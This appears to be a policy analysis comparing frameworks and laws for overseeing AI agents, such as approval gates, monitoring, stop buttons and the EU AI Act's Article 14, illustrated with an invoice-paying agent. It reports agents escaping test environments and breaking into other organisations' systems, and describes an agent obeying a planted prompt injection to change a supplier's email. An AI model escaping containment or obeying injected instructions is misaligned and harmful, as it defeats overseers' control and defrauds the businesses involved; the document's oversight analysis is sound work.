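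Rollback belongs in the control category only if control includes limiting the damage after the agent has crossed a boundary. Restoring a supplier's record does not keep the agent within its boundaries. Manheim and Homewood would call the same repair remedial oversight.

The taxonomy sorts tests by purpose, so they appear in four of its five categories. Tests of an agent's values fall under alignment, tests of a control protocol under control, tests of how well agents cooperate under visibility, and tests with hostile inputs under security. This would help a company understand why it runs each test, but a company looking for all its testing duties would have to search four categories.

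The guide accepts that one intervention may serve several purposes, as its fictional cases show. In one, an agent called Sentinel that moderates an online forum starts removing legitimate political posts. Its statistics show that it is flagging far more posts than users are reporting, so it pauses the removals, keeps observing, and writes a summary for the human moderators, who adjust its settings. The guide presents this as an example of a shutdown mechanism, but the intervention also depends on monitoring, human review, and the agent itself, which would have kept removing posts if it had misjudged its statistics.

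Purposes can also conflict. The detailed activity logs that Chan and colleagues discussed, for example, increase visibility but may reduce privacy. An earlier workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, named visibility, control, trustworthiness, security and privacy as objectives for agent design.

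Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) goes further and allows each measure several purposes from the start. It maps logging to the principles of accountability, safety and security; an agent kill switch to safety and human-centred design; and sandboxing to safety and security. This avoids choosing a single purpose, but all three measures fall under safety, so a company can't use that label to tell them apart.

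A classification by purpose is most useful to people deciding what to develop or fund, and IAPS wrote its guide for readers new to the field. The classification shows them, for example, that a liability law and an activity log serve different purposes and may depend on each other. The guide omits when each measure applies and mentions human reviewers only in passing. It also describes its examples as largely untested, although companies have since adopted several, including activity logs and systems in which one model checks another.

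### Lists of practices and functions

In December 2023, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. Few companies then had agents in regular use, and the paper offered a starting point for agreeing on good practice. It lists seven practices:

- Evaluate whether the agent is suitable for the task.
- Constrain its action space and require approval for some actions.
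- Give it sensible default behaviour.
- Make its activity legible to people.
- Monitor it automatically.
- Make it possible to trace the agent to someone responsible.
- Make sure people can interrupt it.

The list divides practices by what someone has to do, and it is meant for the people who have to do it: the model's developer, the company that deploys the system, and the user. This makes it easy to turn into a work plan. But it combines permissions and approvals in one practice and spreads monitoring over at least two. It also has no separate practice for undoing an agent's actions, so a company could follow all seven practices and still have no way to restore its supplier database.

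*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), from a group at the Centre for the Governance of AI that included Alan Chan, defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that influence how agents interact with the world. It compares this infrastructure to HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser and a website communicate securely over an untrusted network. Agent infrastructure has three functions: attributing actions and other information to particular agents or people, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harmful actions.

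If the invoice agent pays a supplier through its bank, for example, attribution could let the bank confirm which company the agent represents. A commitment device, such as an escrow account that releases the money once the goods arrive, would shape the transaction. Infrastructure for remedies could include a shared procedure for asking another bank to return a payment. The company could not build these by itself, because other organisations would have to adopt the same systems.

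The approach therefore suits banks, platforms, standards bodies and governments better than a single deployer. It might also have helped Hugging Face, which ended an intrusion by OpenAI's agents before anyone knew whose agents they were. But agents that have broken out of a test environment may not present their identifiers. By design, the three functions also leave out much of what happens inside a company, such as how an agent's model was trained or whether the finance manager is too tired to read a request.

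*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) adds the user interface as a third place to intervene, alongside the agent's own system and the infrastructure outside it. A program inside the agent that looks for prompt injections is a system-level measure, a protocol between two agents is an infrastructure measure, and a button that interrupts an agent is an interface measure. Regulators can use this classification to decide which product to examine, but many measures need parts in more than one place. A stop button, for example, does little if the system behind it doesn't respond to the signal.

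### Runtime oversight and governance

For Shi and DiFranzo, oversight of a particular action concerns when the agent may proceed, pause, ask, stop or hand over to someone else. Governance concerns who authorised the action, what record makes it reviewable, who may question it and what repair is still possible. Manheim and Homewood treat oversight mainly as part of governance or as something done after the fact, so the two schemes use the word in almost opposite ways. Shi and DiFranzo would call the finance manager's approval of a large payment oversight, while Manheim and Homewood would call it control.

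Shi and DiFranzo also consider experience conditions, meaning whether people can understand and use these arrangements. For example, a confirmation screen may show too little about a booking for a traveller to notice that the agent has chosen the wrong flight.

They object to simple lists of features because an agent can have logs, human review and rollback without having all of them for the same action. They therefore follow one action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. The fraud with the planted email address shows why this helps:

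| Stage | What happens in the fraud |
|---|---|
| Permission | The policy lets the agent edit a supplier's email address |
| Action | The agent replaces the address with the attacker's |
| Trace | The log records the edit |
| Checkpoint | None, because only a change of bank account needs approval |
| Validation | The manager later checks the new bank account by writing to the planted address |
| Recovery | The company can restore the record but may not recover the money |
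| Contestation | The supplier may have no way to challenge the edit until a payment is missing |

The table shows that no one could stop the harmful edit and that the later check relied on evidence the attacker had supplied. A list of measures would still make the company look well protected, because it has all four kinds.

Shi and DiFranzo coded the 63 public documents described earlier to see how well they cover such stages. They required more than a mention. Recovery had to repair an effect of the action, so a retry that merely repeated the task did not count. Running the same model again did not automatically count as an independent check. A review counted as a checkpoint only if the document showed that it came before a consequential action.

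Many documents came close to meeting these rules. Besides the few that clearly showed these functions, 40 partially showed where a checkpoint was and 38 partially showed recovery. The usual problem was a promise of human review or rollback that didn't make clear when the review would happen or what the rollback would restore. The only clear account of how to challenge a decision came from general work on contestable AI, not from any of the 46 research papers.

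Shi and DiFranzo then searched the available text for related words. The average hit rate was 0.49 for terms about tools, actions and records, and 0.11 for terms about checkpoints, independent checks, recovery and appeals. This supports the overall pattern, though a document can mention "rollback" without describing a working rollback mechanism.

One person did most of the coding, and the study reports no measure of agreement with a second coder. Another coder might well move some documents between "clear" and "partial", which would affect the small counts most. But far more documents were rated "clear" for records than for recovery, so a few changes would not remove the difference.

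The scheme is meant for people who write or use documentation about agents, including auditors and people harmed by an agent they never used. It does not measure whether the mechanisms work, and it barely covers training, which happens before there is an action to follow. Shi and DiFranzo do not recommend all seven stages for every action. A read-only search may need no checkpoint, while an irreversible action needs a stronger one because it has no recovery stage.

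## How governments and regulators group the measures

A government that groups measures also has to say who should carry them out and whether doing so is mandatory. Of the documents below, only the EU's AI Act is a law that binds private companies. Australia's standard for its own agencies uses "must" in places but describes itself as best-practice guidance. Singapore's framework, the guidance from six cyber security agencies and the technical standards are voluntary, although a contract can make any of them binding on the companies that sign it.

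### Singapore's four dimensions

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, records. The framework advises organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. It divides the work by task, in roughly the order in which a company would take it up:

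- Assess and bound the risks upfront.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable.
- Implement technical controls and processes.
- Enable end users to act responsibly.

Permissions fall mainly under the first of these "dimensions", as do procedures for taking a faulty agent offline. Human approval falls under the second. The third covers monitoring after deployment and includes termination as a possible response to an alert, so the company plans for a shutdown under the first dimension but carries it out under the third.

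The framework splits permissions in a similar way. One of its case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The hardware also keeps salaries and account numbers from the agent, which receives only reference codes. These are permissions, but IMDA presents them under technical controls, apparently because the case is about enforcing limits rather than choosing them. The invoice company would find advice about its payment cap in both places.

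In May 2026 IMDA published version 1.5, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The four dimensions stayed the same. The new version adds controls and logging to its list of an agent's core components, alongside the model and its tools. It also covers risks that arise between agents, such as when one offers customers refunds and another blocks them. The risk assessment now includes the complexity of the system and the use of an outside supplier's agents. The new version also explains how to choose between controls, and generally prefers limits enforced by software to instructions in a prompt. A section on managing changes recommends a fuller review for a new model than for a reworded prompt.

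The revision suggests that companies check whether human reviewers are still paying attention by recording how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. IMDA warns that a low rejection rate or a very short response time may indicate rubber-stamping. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret, however, because even a perfect reviewer rejects very little when nearly all the actions are correct. A company would learn more by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

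IMDA also recommends that a system refuse any action that needs approval when nobody is available to approve it. This rules out a veto window for actions on the approval list.

### Six agencies' risks and life-cycle stages

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. It is general advice on cyber security and creates no legal duties. It first sorts what can go wrong into five kinds of risk:

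- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is weak, for example because the system checks permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, misleads people or obeys an attacker.
- **Structural:** a failure spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can establish what caused an action.

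One incident can involve several of these risks. In the fraud with the planted email address, the agent could edit the address, which is a privilege risk, and it obeyed the attacker, which is a behaviour risk.

The guidance then changes its dividing principle and arranges its recommendations by stage of the life cycle. The design stage is mainly for developers, development is for developers and vendors, and the last two stages are for vendors and operators. All four kinds of measure recur throughout:

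| Stage | Permissions | Approval | Monitoring | Stopping and undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Separate identities with narrow roles | Human approval at set points in the work | Live monitoring at set points | Interruption during a task, reversal afterwards |
| Development | A list of approved tools; no agent can change its own privileges | Several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and a person must also approve high-stakes ones | Logs of tool use and messages between agents | Return to an earlier version of the agent |
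| Deployment | Access that grows in phases | A second agent checks new tasks against policy | Continuous evaluation to decide whether to extend or reduce access | The agent stops when uncertain and refers the matter to a person |
| Operation | Credentials issued only when a high-impact action needs them | Human approval of high-impact actions | Independent monitors compare agents' reports with logs | Limits that interrupt long-running tasks |

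Developers and operators can go straight to the stages that concern them, but a company that wants to know whether it could stop its agent has to read all four, because the guidance has no separate section on shutdown. At the development stage, "rollback" means only restoring an earlier version of the agent's behaviour. Restoring last week's version of the invoice agent would not correct the supplier records that this week's version had changed.

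The agencies insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. The agent can still ask for help in other cases, but it cannot skip a required approval.

The agencies are also more cautious than IMDA about which tasks agents should do. They advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution would be enough. Taken literally, this advice probably excludes the invoice agent, which handles bank details and sends money. IMDA, by contrast, offers Terminal 3's payroll agent as a model for others. The agencies also explain how to approve high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks.

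### Australia's standard for its own agencies

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has written an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard for government bodies. The addendum is also arranged by life cycle, but in more detail. Some criteria apply throughout, and the rest are grouped under design, data, training, evaluation, integration, monitoring and decommissioning.

The Digital Transformation Agency places approvals in the design stage, where agencies set the points at which a workflow needs a decision. It puts access controls on tools under integration and gives monitoring its own stage, but applies human oversight to the whole life cycle. Criterion AGT.1.2 requires agencies to keep a human either in the loop or on the loop, and each agency can choose which. Agencies should also enable people to intervene in high-risk or irreversible actions.

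The existing standard covers kill switches and rollback under decommissioning, in criterion 147. Agencies should be able to halt an agent or a whole system quickly, contain the harm and restore the last known safe state. Decommissioning suits tasks such as withdrawing an old agent's credentials, but an agency needs a kill switch from the day an agent starts work. A team that follows the standard stage by stage would reach this criterion last.

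Another criterion requires agencies to explain how their agents make decisions. It suggests recording the model's chain of thought, and prompting the model to "think step-by-step" to produce one. IMDA tells reviewers that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. An agency could therefore satisfy the Australian criterion with an unreliable explanation.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

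The AI Act assigns duties according to how risky a use is and who is responsible for it. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Some high-risk systems are parts of products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The rest have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the two articles probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent, though they would usually apply to an agent that screens job applicants.

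Article 14 mainly places a duty on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The article also lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| The overseer must be able to | Example with a recruitment agent | Nearest kind of measure |
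|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | A recruiter knows that the agent misreads unusual careers, and notices when rejections double | Monitoring |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The software reminds a recruiter who has accepted 200 recommendations in a row to check some of them independently | None of the four |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows what a score of 70 means | None of the four |
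| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter invites a candidate whom the agent had rejected | Approval beforehand, or rollback afterwards |
| Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure | The recruiter halts the agent partway through sending 300 rejections | Shutdown |

The stop must halt the system "in a safe state". For the recruitment agent, that state should at least include a reliable record of which candidates have already received a rejection.

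The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is a weak requirement. A recruiter can be aware of the bias and still accept a bad recommendation at the end of a long day, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that many would.

None of the five abilities requires a person to approve each action. An agent that rejects applicants by itself could satisfy Article 14 as long as someone can monitor, override and stop it, although data protection law separately restricts such fully automated decisions. The article explicitly requires approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

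Permissions appear in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a law's purpose. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, systems should, where appropriate, have built-in operational constraints that they cannot override. The EU thus counts a software limit as a human oversight measure even if no person is present when it takes effect.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, a duty also summarised in Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. The deployer must also give those people the support they need, monitor the system, and keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer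 must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work.

So the provider supplies the stop button, and the deployer must assign someone to operate it and, in some cases, must use it. The deployer would be in breach if the recruiter overseeing the agent lacked the authority to suspend it, even if the button worked.

Neither article applies yet. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers both deployers' and providers' duties, since it applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include both articles, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change in July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the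 slow creation of national authorities, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

### Whether the Act fits agents

The European Commission says the Act's existing definitions cover agents, but it calls its thinking on them preliminary. Several parts of the Act already apply to agents, including its ban on harmful manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to design agents so that people who deal with them know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* explains that the notice must come at the start of the first interaction, and that an agent that talks only to other machines does not need one. The invoice agent probably needs one because it writes to suppliers' staff.

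The Act also regulates the model inside an agent. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. If it does, the provider must assess and manage the model's risks, including those from its use in agents.

*AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. These are not strictly binding, but regulators are likely to follow them. According to a notice reposted in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission also planned guidelines during 2026 on how to apply the high-risk requirements. The guidelines on applying the requirements would matter more to someone designing an approval gate or a stop button, since Article 14 is one of those requirements.

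Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a law designed for conventional AI systems can be ill-suited to agents, partly because of how it divides enforcement and how much it relies on industry to regulate itself. The Act's risk categories are also hard to apply to agents because they depend on a system's intended purpose, and a general office agent may have no single purpose. If an employee who doesn't know the Act asks the agent just once to rank job applicants, the company may have turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14.

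Article 14's wording also fits agents less well than it fits some other systems. A person can disregard or reverse an "output" such as a credit score before it affects anyone. This is harder with an agent, whose output may be an email that a candidate has already read, or the fortieth step in a task whose earlier steps all looked reasonable.

The Act's general terms leave room for interpretation, and the power to intervene in a system's operation is not limited to single outputs. Technical standards could define a safe stop for an agent with scheduled jobs and sub-agents. The Act's coverage of agents is clearer than its requirements for them. Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, but it currently gives providers little guidance on which of an agent's thousands of actions that person should see.

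The first major test may come from a different part of the Act. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission had already asked the companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

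Because the high-risk rules do not apply yet, the investigations would presumably be based on the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, these rules have allowed the Commission to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Some lawyers quoted in that coverage argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that they had intended to test in isolation. The dispute would then depend on whether a test still counts as a laboratory test when an agent escapes into real systems. If the exemption applies, the Act would do little to regulate how developers contain a model before release, which is when these agents did their damage.

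### Human oversight in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), came out of an international meeting that Singapore organised in May. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and it describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, grouped by stage:

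| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

The principle of least privilege covers permissions, and runtime assurance covers continuous monitoring. Under human oversight, the tenth principle, people make structured decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. This includes in-the-loop approval, on-the-loop monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. OpenAI's browser agent Operator combines several forms. It asks users to confirm actions with real-world effects, requires them to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

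Interruptibility is a separate principle. It requires that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. The AI Act instead treats the stop function as one of the overseer's abilities. Separating interruptibility from oversight lets a company test whether its stop function works before it decides who reviews what. The principle also requires whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs, whether the deployer, a platform provider or both, to reverse the agent's effects there when necessary.

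For human oversight, the companion report recommends "graduated autonomy", in which an agent that has proved reliable needs fewer approvals. This would spare reviewers some routine requests, but a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. After 3,000 payments without an error, the invoice company could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, there could still be two wrong payments every five days. The estimate also holds only if future payments resemble past ones, and a fraudster has an incentive to wait until the company has relaxed its checks.

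Bengio and colleagues find that different jurisdictions are arriving at similar principles. China's framework, for instance, calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. The Consensus also resembles Singapore's own framework, but this is weaker evidence of agreement because IMDA staff helped produce both. The companion report does not cover how to retire an agent, the stage at which Australia's standard places its kill switches. It also does not address agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals.

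### NIST and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage with agents. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to make agents trusted, interoperable and secure. NIST had also invited comments on the security of agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, Microsoft replied that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, while Anthropic and Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a central weakness. Neither the initiative nor the consultation imposes duties.

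NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, is also voluntary. It divides an organisation's work into four functions, govern, map, measure and manage. Map includes procedures for human oversight, measure includes monitoring a system in use, and manage includes switching off a system that behaves badly. The framework was written before agents were common, and it has no category for what an agent's tools may do. The invoice company could use it to decide who is responsible for the agent, but would need other guidance for the payment policy.

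ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification published in 2024 by two international standards bodies, covers the controllability of automated AI systems. ISO calls a system controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in its functioning. ISO can publish technical specifications while a subject is still developing, and compliance with this one is voluntary.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, divides the subject by what an intervention involves. Someone has to observe the system's state and be able to change it, for example from running to stopped. Control then has to pass between the system and a person, which takes time and effort and may happen while the situation is uncertain. The last part covers verification and validation. Monitoring corresponds to observing the state, and shutdown to changing it. An approval gate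 resembles a brief transfer of control over one decision, while permissions don't clearly fit any of the categories.

The specification covers the handover more fully than the other documents do. When a clerk takes over from the invoice agent midday, some suppliers have been paid, some payments are pending at the bank, and some invoices are still unread. Testing the stop button would not show how long the clerk needs to work out the status of each invoice.

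## The same measures under different classifications

A company that sells to customers in both Singapore and the EU may have to describe the same payment cap, clerk and stop button under several schemes. The table below classifies eight measures applied to the invoice agent under five of these schemes. The veto window gives a clerk ten minutes to cancel a payment before it goes out automatically. At the agent's usual pace, about eight payments are in the window at any moment.

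Article 14 of the AI Act probably would not cover an agent that pays suppliers, so its column assumes the agent is high-risk. A dagger (†) marks an inference. Entries without a dagger follow the source's own classification of that kind of measure, although no source discusses this particular agent.

| Measure | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood | *AI Agent Governance* (IAPS) | IMDA (Singapore) | Article 14 |
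|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cap | On the loop, anticipatory | Control | Control† | Bounding risks; technical controls | Built-in constraint |
| Approval of large payments | In the loop | Control | Control | Human oversight | Possible oversight measure, not required† |
| Ten-minute veto window | On the loop, synchronous | Oversight that triggers a control† | Control† | Human oversight† | Ability to override† |
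| Model that blocks suspicious payments | No human position† | Control† | Control | Technical controls | No clear place† |
| Alert to staff | On the loop, if staff can intervene† | Oversight | Visibility† | Human oversight; technical controls | Ability to monitor† |
| Weekly log review | On the loop, asynchronous | Oversight | Visibility† | Technical controls | Ability to monitor† |
| Stop button | On the loop, synchronous† | Control | Control | Bounding risks; technical controls | Ability to stop the system |
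| Simulated attack before release | Outside the taxonomy† | Oversight | Security and robustness | Technical controls; human accountability | Outside the article† |

Only one entry in the Singapore column is an inference, compared with six in the Article 14 column. Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, so a provider has to work out which measures make that possible. Even the entry for the payment cap comes from a recital.

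### Where the schemes agree

Most of the schemes separate limits set beforehand, intervention while the agent works, and review afterwards. Baum and Laux call these anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous, while Manheim and Homewood use "ex-ante", "in-flight" and "ex-post". The exception is the IAPS guide, which sorts measures by purpose. It puts the stop button and restrictions on tools together in its control category, although a company uses them at very different times.

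The schemes differ slightly in what they mean by "beforehand". Suppose the finance manager lowers the payment cap in the agent's third month. For Baum and Laux this is anticipatory, because it affects payments the agent has not yet made. Manheim and Homewood usually mean before deployment, and would describe the new cap as a control that someone changed after an oversight decision. The difference is only verbal, because the agent has the same cap either way.

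The three periods make a rough checklist, and the eight measures cover all of them. But a company that checked only the timing of its measures would miss that none of the eight repairs damage. If the weekly review finds that the agent has damaged a supplier's record, the company still needs a backup to restore it. Manheim and Homewood note that correcting errors afterwards depends on being able to reverse them at an acceptable cost, as banks sometimes can with fraudulent transactions.

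The schemes also differ on whether to call a stop button control or oversight, but this has little effect on how anyone should build one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers put the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop, so that it does not depend on the model's cooperation. They should also provide milder options, such as slowing, pausing or isolating the agent. Deployers then decide how serious an anomaly must be to justify each response.

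### The approval gate

Manheim and Homewood class the finance manager's approval of a 20,000 euro payment as control, while IMDA treats it as human oversight. Baum and Laux describe the manager as in the loop, which they distinguish from oversight.

The disagreement over control and human oversight is mostly about terminology here. Manheim and Homewood list inattention, boredom and lost skills among the ways human control can fail, and they warn that some systems include a person only as a formality. IMDA gives similar warnings under the heading of oversight. In one IMDA case study, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, explains complex commands and any side effects in plain language before a user approves them. These explanations would help the user just as much if Tencent called the approval a control.

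Baum and Laux's distinction can reveal a missing role. Their overseer stands outside the process and can correct any part of it, including the person who approves decisions. If the finance manager approves everything after four in the afternoon without reading it, an overseer could redesign the approval screen, move some of the work to a deputy or replace the manager. A company that regards the manager as its overseer may not notice that nobody fills this outside role. Baum and Laux suggest dividing the role into layers, including one that checks compliance with the law and the company's own rules.

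The distinction may also affect what counts as compliance. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux argue that this wording naturally calls for a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act calls for an effective overseer.

Suppose a recruiter approves, without reading, every rejection that a recruitment agent proposes. A person has taken part in each decision, as the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require, but nobody has overseen the agent effectively. Now suppose another recruiter reads the rejections during a veto window and stops the bad ones. This probably protects applicants better, but the rejections that go out without the recruiter's approval might still count as solely automated. The difference is smaller in practice because European data protection authorities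 do not accept token human involvement under Article 22.

Article 14 also contains an approval gate, since two people must usually confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. This is hard to reconcile with Baum and Laux's definition, under which approving a decision is not oversight. But they allow one person to hold both roles, and they do not claim to be interpreting the Act's own terms, so a provider should not conclude from their taxonomy that approvals cannot count towards compliance with Article 14.

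### Rules set in advance

Manheim and Homewood classify both the payment cap and the approval of payments as control. Baum and Laux say that approving a payment is not in itself oversight, but setting the cap can be. However, someone who sets a cap and forgets about it does not meet their definition of an overseer.

The cap blocks the same payments under both schemes, but the schemes lead a company to look for different gaps. According to Manheim and Homewood, rules can replace human supervision only if their designers have formalised every relevant situation. Engineers can do this for a fuel injection pump, which works too fast for a person to supervise. If the invoice company checked its policy against this condition, it might notice that it has no rule about changes to suppliers' email addresses.

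Anticipatory involvement, by contrast, requires someone to keep checking whether the agent's permitted actions are still suitably limited. Looking for evidence of these checks might reveal that nobody has reviewed the policy since the agent started work. The company needs to look for both gaps in the policy and a lack of review, because a complete policy can go out of date and a manager can review an incomplete one every month without noticing what it lacks.

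The label can also change who owes a duty. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects every applicant who scores below 60. If the vendor has fixed that threshold, it is part of the design, and an employer that dislikes it can do little except stop using the agent. If the employer can change the threshold, and setting it counts as human oversight, Article 26 of the AI Act would require the employer to assign that task to someone qualified. If setting it counts only as configuration, the employer would still have to follow the vendor's instructions, but the person choosing the number might not need those qualifications.

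### Whether anticipatory oversight can satisfy Article 14

Baum and colleagues argue that writing and revising the rules for an agent is compatible with Article 14. They reason that oversight must be effective, so if reacting to a fast agent is not effective enough, people need to do some of the work in advance.

In this argument, three properties of a suitable system correspond to the abilities that Article 14 requires. If people can compare the agent's work with its written agenda, they can understand and monitor the agent. If the agenda contains reasons as well as rules, they can interpret the agent's output more easily. If their revisions reliably take effect and the system has mechanisms that halt the agent or hand a case to a person, they can override and stop the agent.

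This covers four of the five abilities but leaves out awareness of automation bias, which is a risk for someone who reads an agent's justifications week after week. An employer would need another measure for that, such as having the reviewer assess some applications before seeing the agent's decision.

Timing is a more serious problem. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use and override its output "in any particular situation". A recruiter who revises the agenda on Friday cannot prevent a rejection that the agent sent on Wednesday. Baum and Laux themselves hold that only synchronous involvement can make a person necessary to the outcome of an individual decision. Anticipatory involvement changes the process that produces later decisions.

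One possible reply is that "in use" covers the whole period in which the employer uses the system, including the Friday revision. This is plausible, but it does not help the applicant the agent rejected on Wednesday. The other is that the agenda can require the agent to stop and refer certain cases to the recruiter before a rejection goes out, for example when it is unsure how to assess an unusual career. But this is reactive oversight, even though someone planned it in advance.

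Anticipatory oversight can therefore be part of compliance and may be necessary for a fast agent, but it probably isn't enough alone. If a provider offered only a settings page and a monthly report, nobody could stop the agent halfway through sending 300 rejections. Courts have not had to decide this because Article 14 does not apply yet.

If the argument is right, the provider would have to build tools for writing the agenda and comparing the agent's actions with it, and the deployer would have to use them. The provider could also do part of the anticipatory work itself by supplying a default agenda.

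Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and Baum and colleagues leave open whether a deployer could do this by writing its own agenda. If so, an employer that gave its agent careful instructions might have more duties than one that accepted the defaults. The Act's definition of substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment, so a provider could reduce the problem by stating in advance which parts of the agenda its customers may rewrite.

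### AI systems that supervise other AI systems

The model that blocks suspicious payments is hard to place in schemes designed around people. Baum and Laux classify only human involvement, so their scheme has no place for the model, though it has one for a person who sets and revises the model's thresholds. The model fits easily under control in the IAPS guide, and probably under technical control in Manheim and Homewood's scheme. IMDA recommends using agents to monitor other agents twice, once as a complement to human oversight and once under technical processes.

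Two of IMDA's case studies suggest why the same measure can be classified differently. One covers TracyAI, the company Cyber Sierra's agent for filling in security questionnaires. A second model judges whether each answer addresses the question and is supported by the evidence, and the answer must also pass a set of numerical tests. If it has not passed both checks after three attempts, the software ends the run. The framework presents this as a technical control.

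Tencent's CodeBuddy also has automated checks, but it refers suspicious commands to the user, even if the user has already approved similar ones. The framework lists this under human oversight. In these two cases, at least, an automated check falls under human oversight if a person makes the final decision.

The invoice company could change the classification of its own blocking model with one setting. If the model refuses a suspicious payment outright, nobody is in or on the loop. If it holds the payment until a clerk releases it, the clerk is in the loop. If it holds the payment for ten minutes and then lets it through unless the clerk stops it, the clerk is on the loop. The model may flag the same payments under all three settings, but if the clerk is at lunch, a flagged payment is refused under the first, delayed under the second and sent under the third. A vendor that calls all three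 "AI oversight" doesn't tell the company what happens to a payment when the clerk is away.

The classification also affects compliance. Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so a provider cannot meet it with a supervising model alone, however accurate the model is. This applies even to a model like Anthropic's automated checker, which blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers did. A provider may still use such a model alongside a human overseer, and the model could help the overseer by pointing out anomalies.

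A company that counts the model as an overseer may also fail to check the model's mistakes. A supplier will probably complain if the model wrongly blocks a payment, but if the model allows a fraudulent one, there may be no complaint for weeks. Someone therefore needs to examine a sample of the payments the model allowed, and adding the model does not by itself assign anyone that job.

### Redrawing the system's boundary

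The judge model in TracyAI could be classified as a separate supervisor or as another component. Manheim and Homewood leave such choices to the managers who document a system. For a company's own records, the choice is largely a matter of wording, as long as the company classifies consistently and tests the whole arrangement.

Baum and Laux similarly have to choose what counts as a process. A vendor could advertise a "human in the loop" by describing only the large payments that the finance manager approves, rather than the whole process of paying suppliers.

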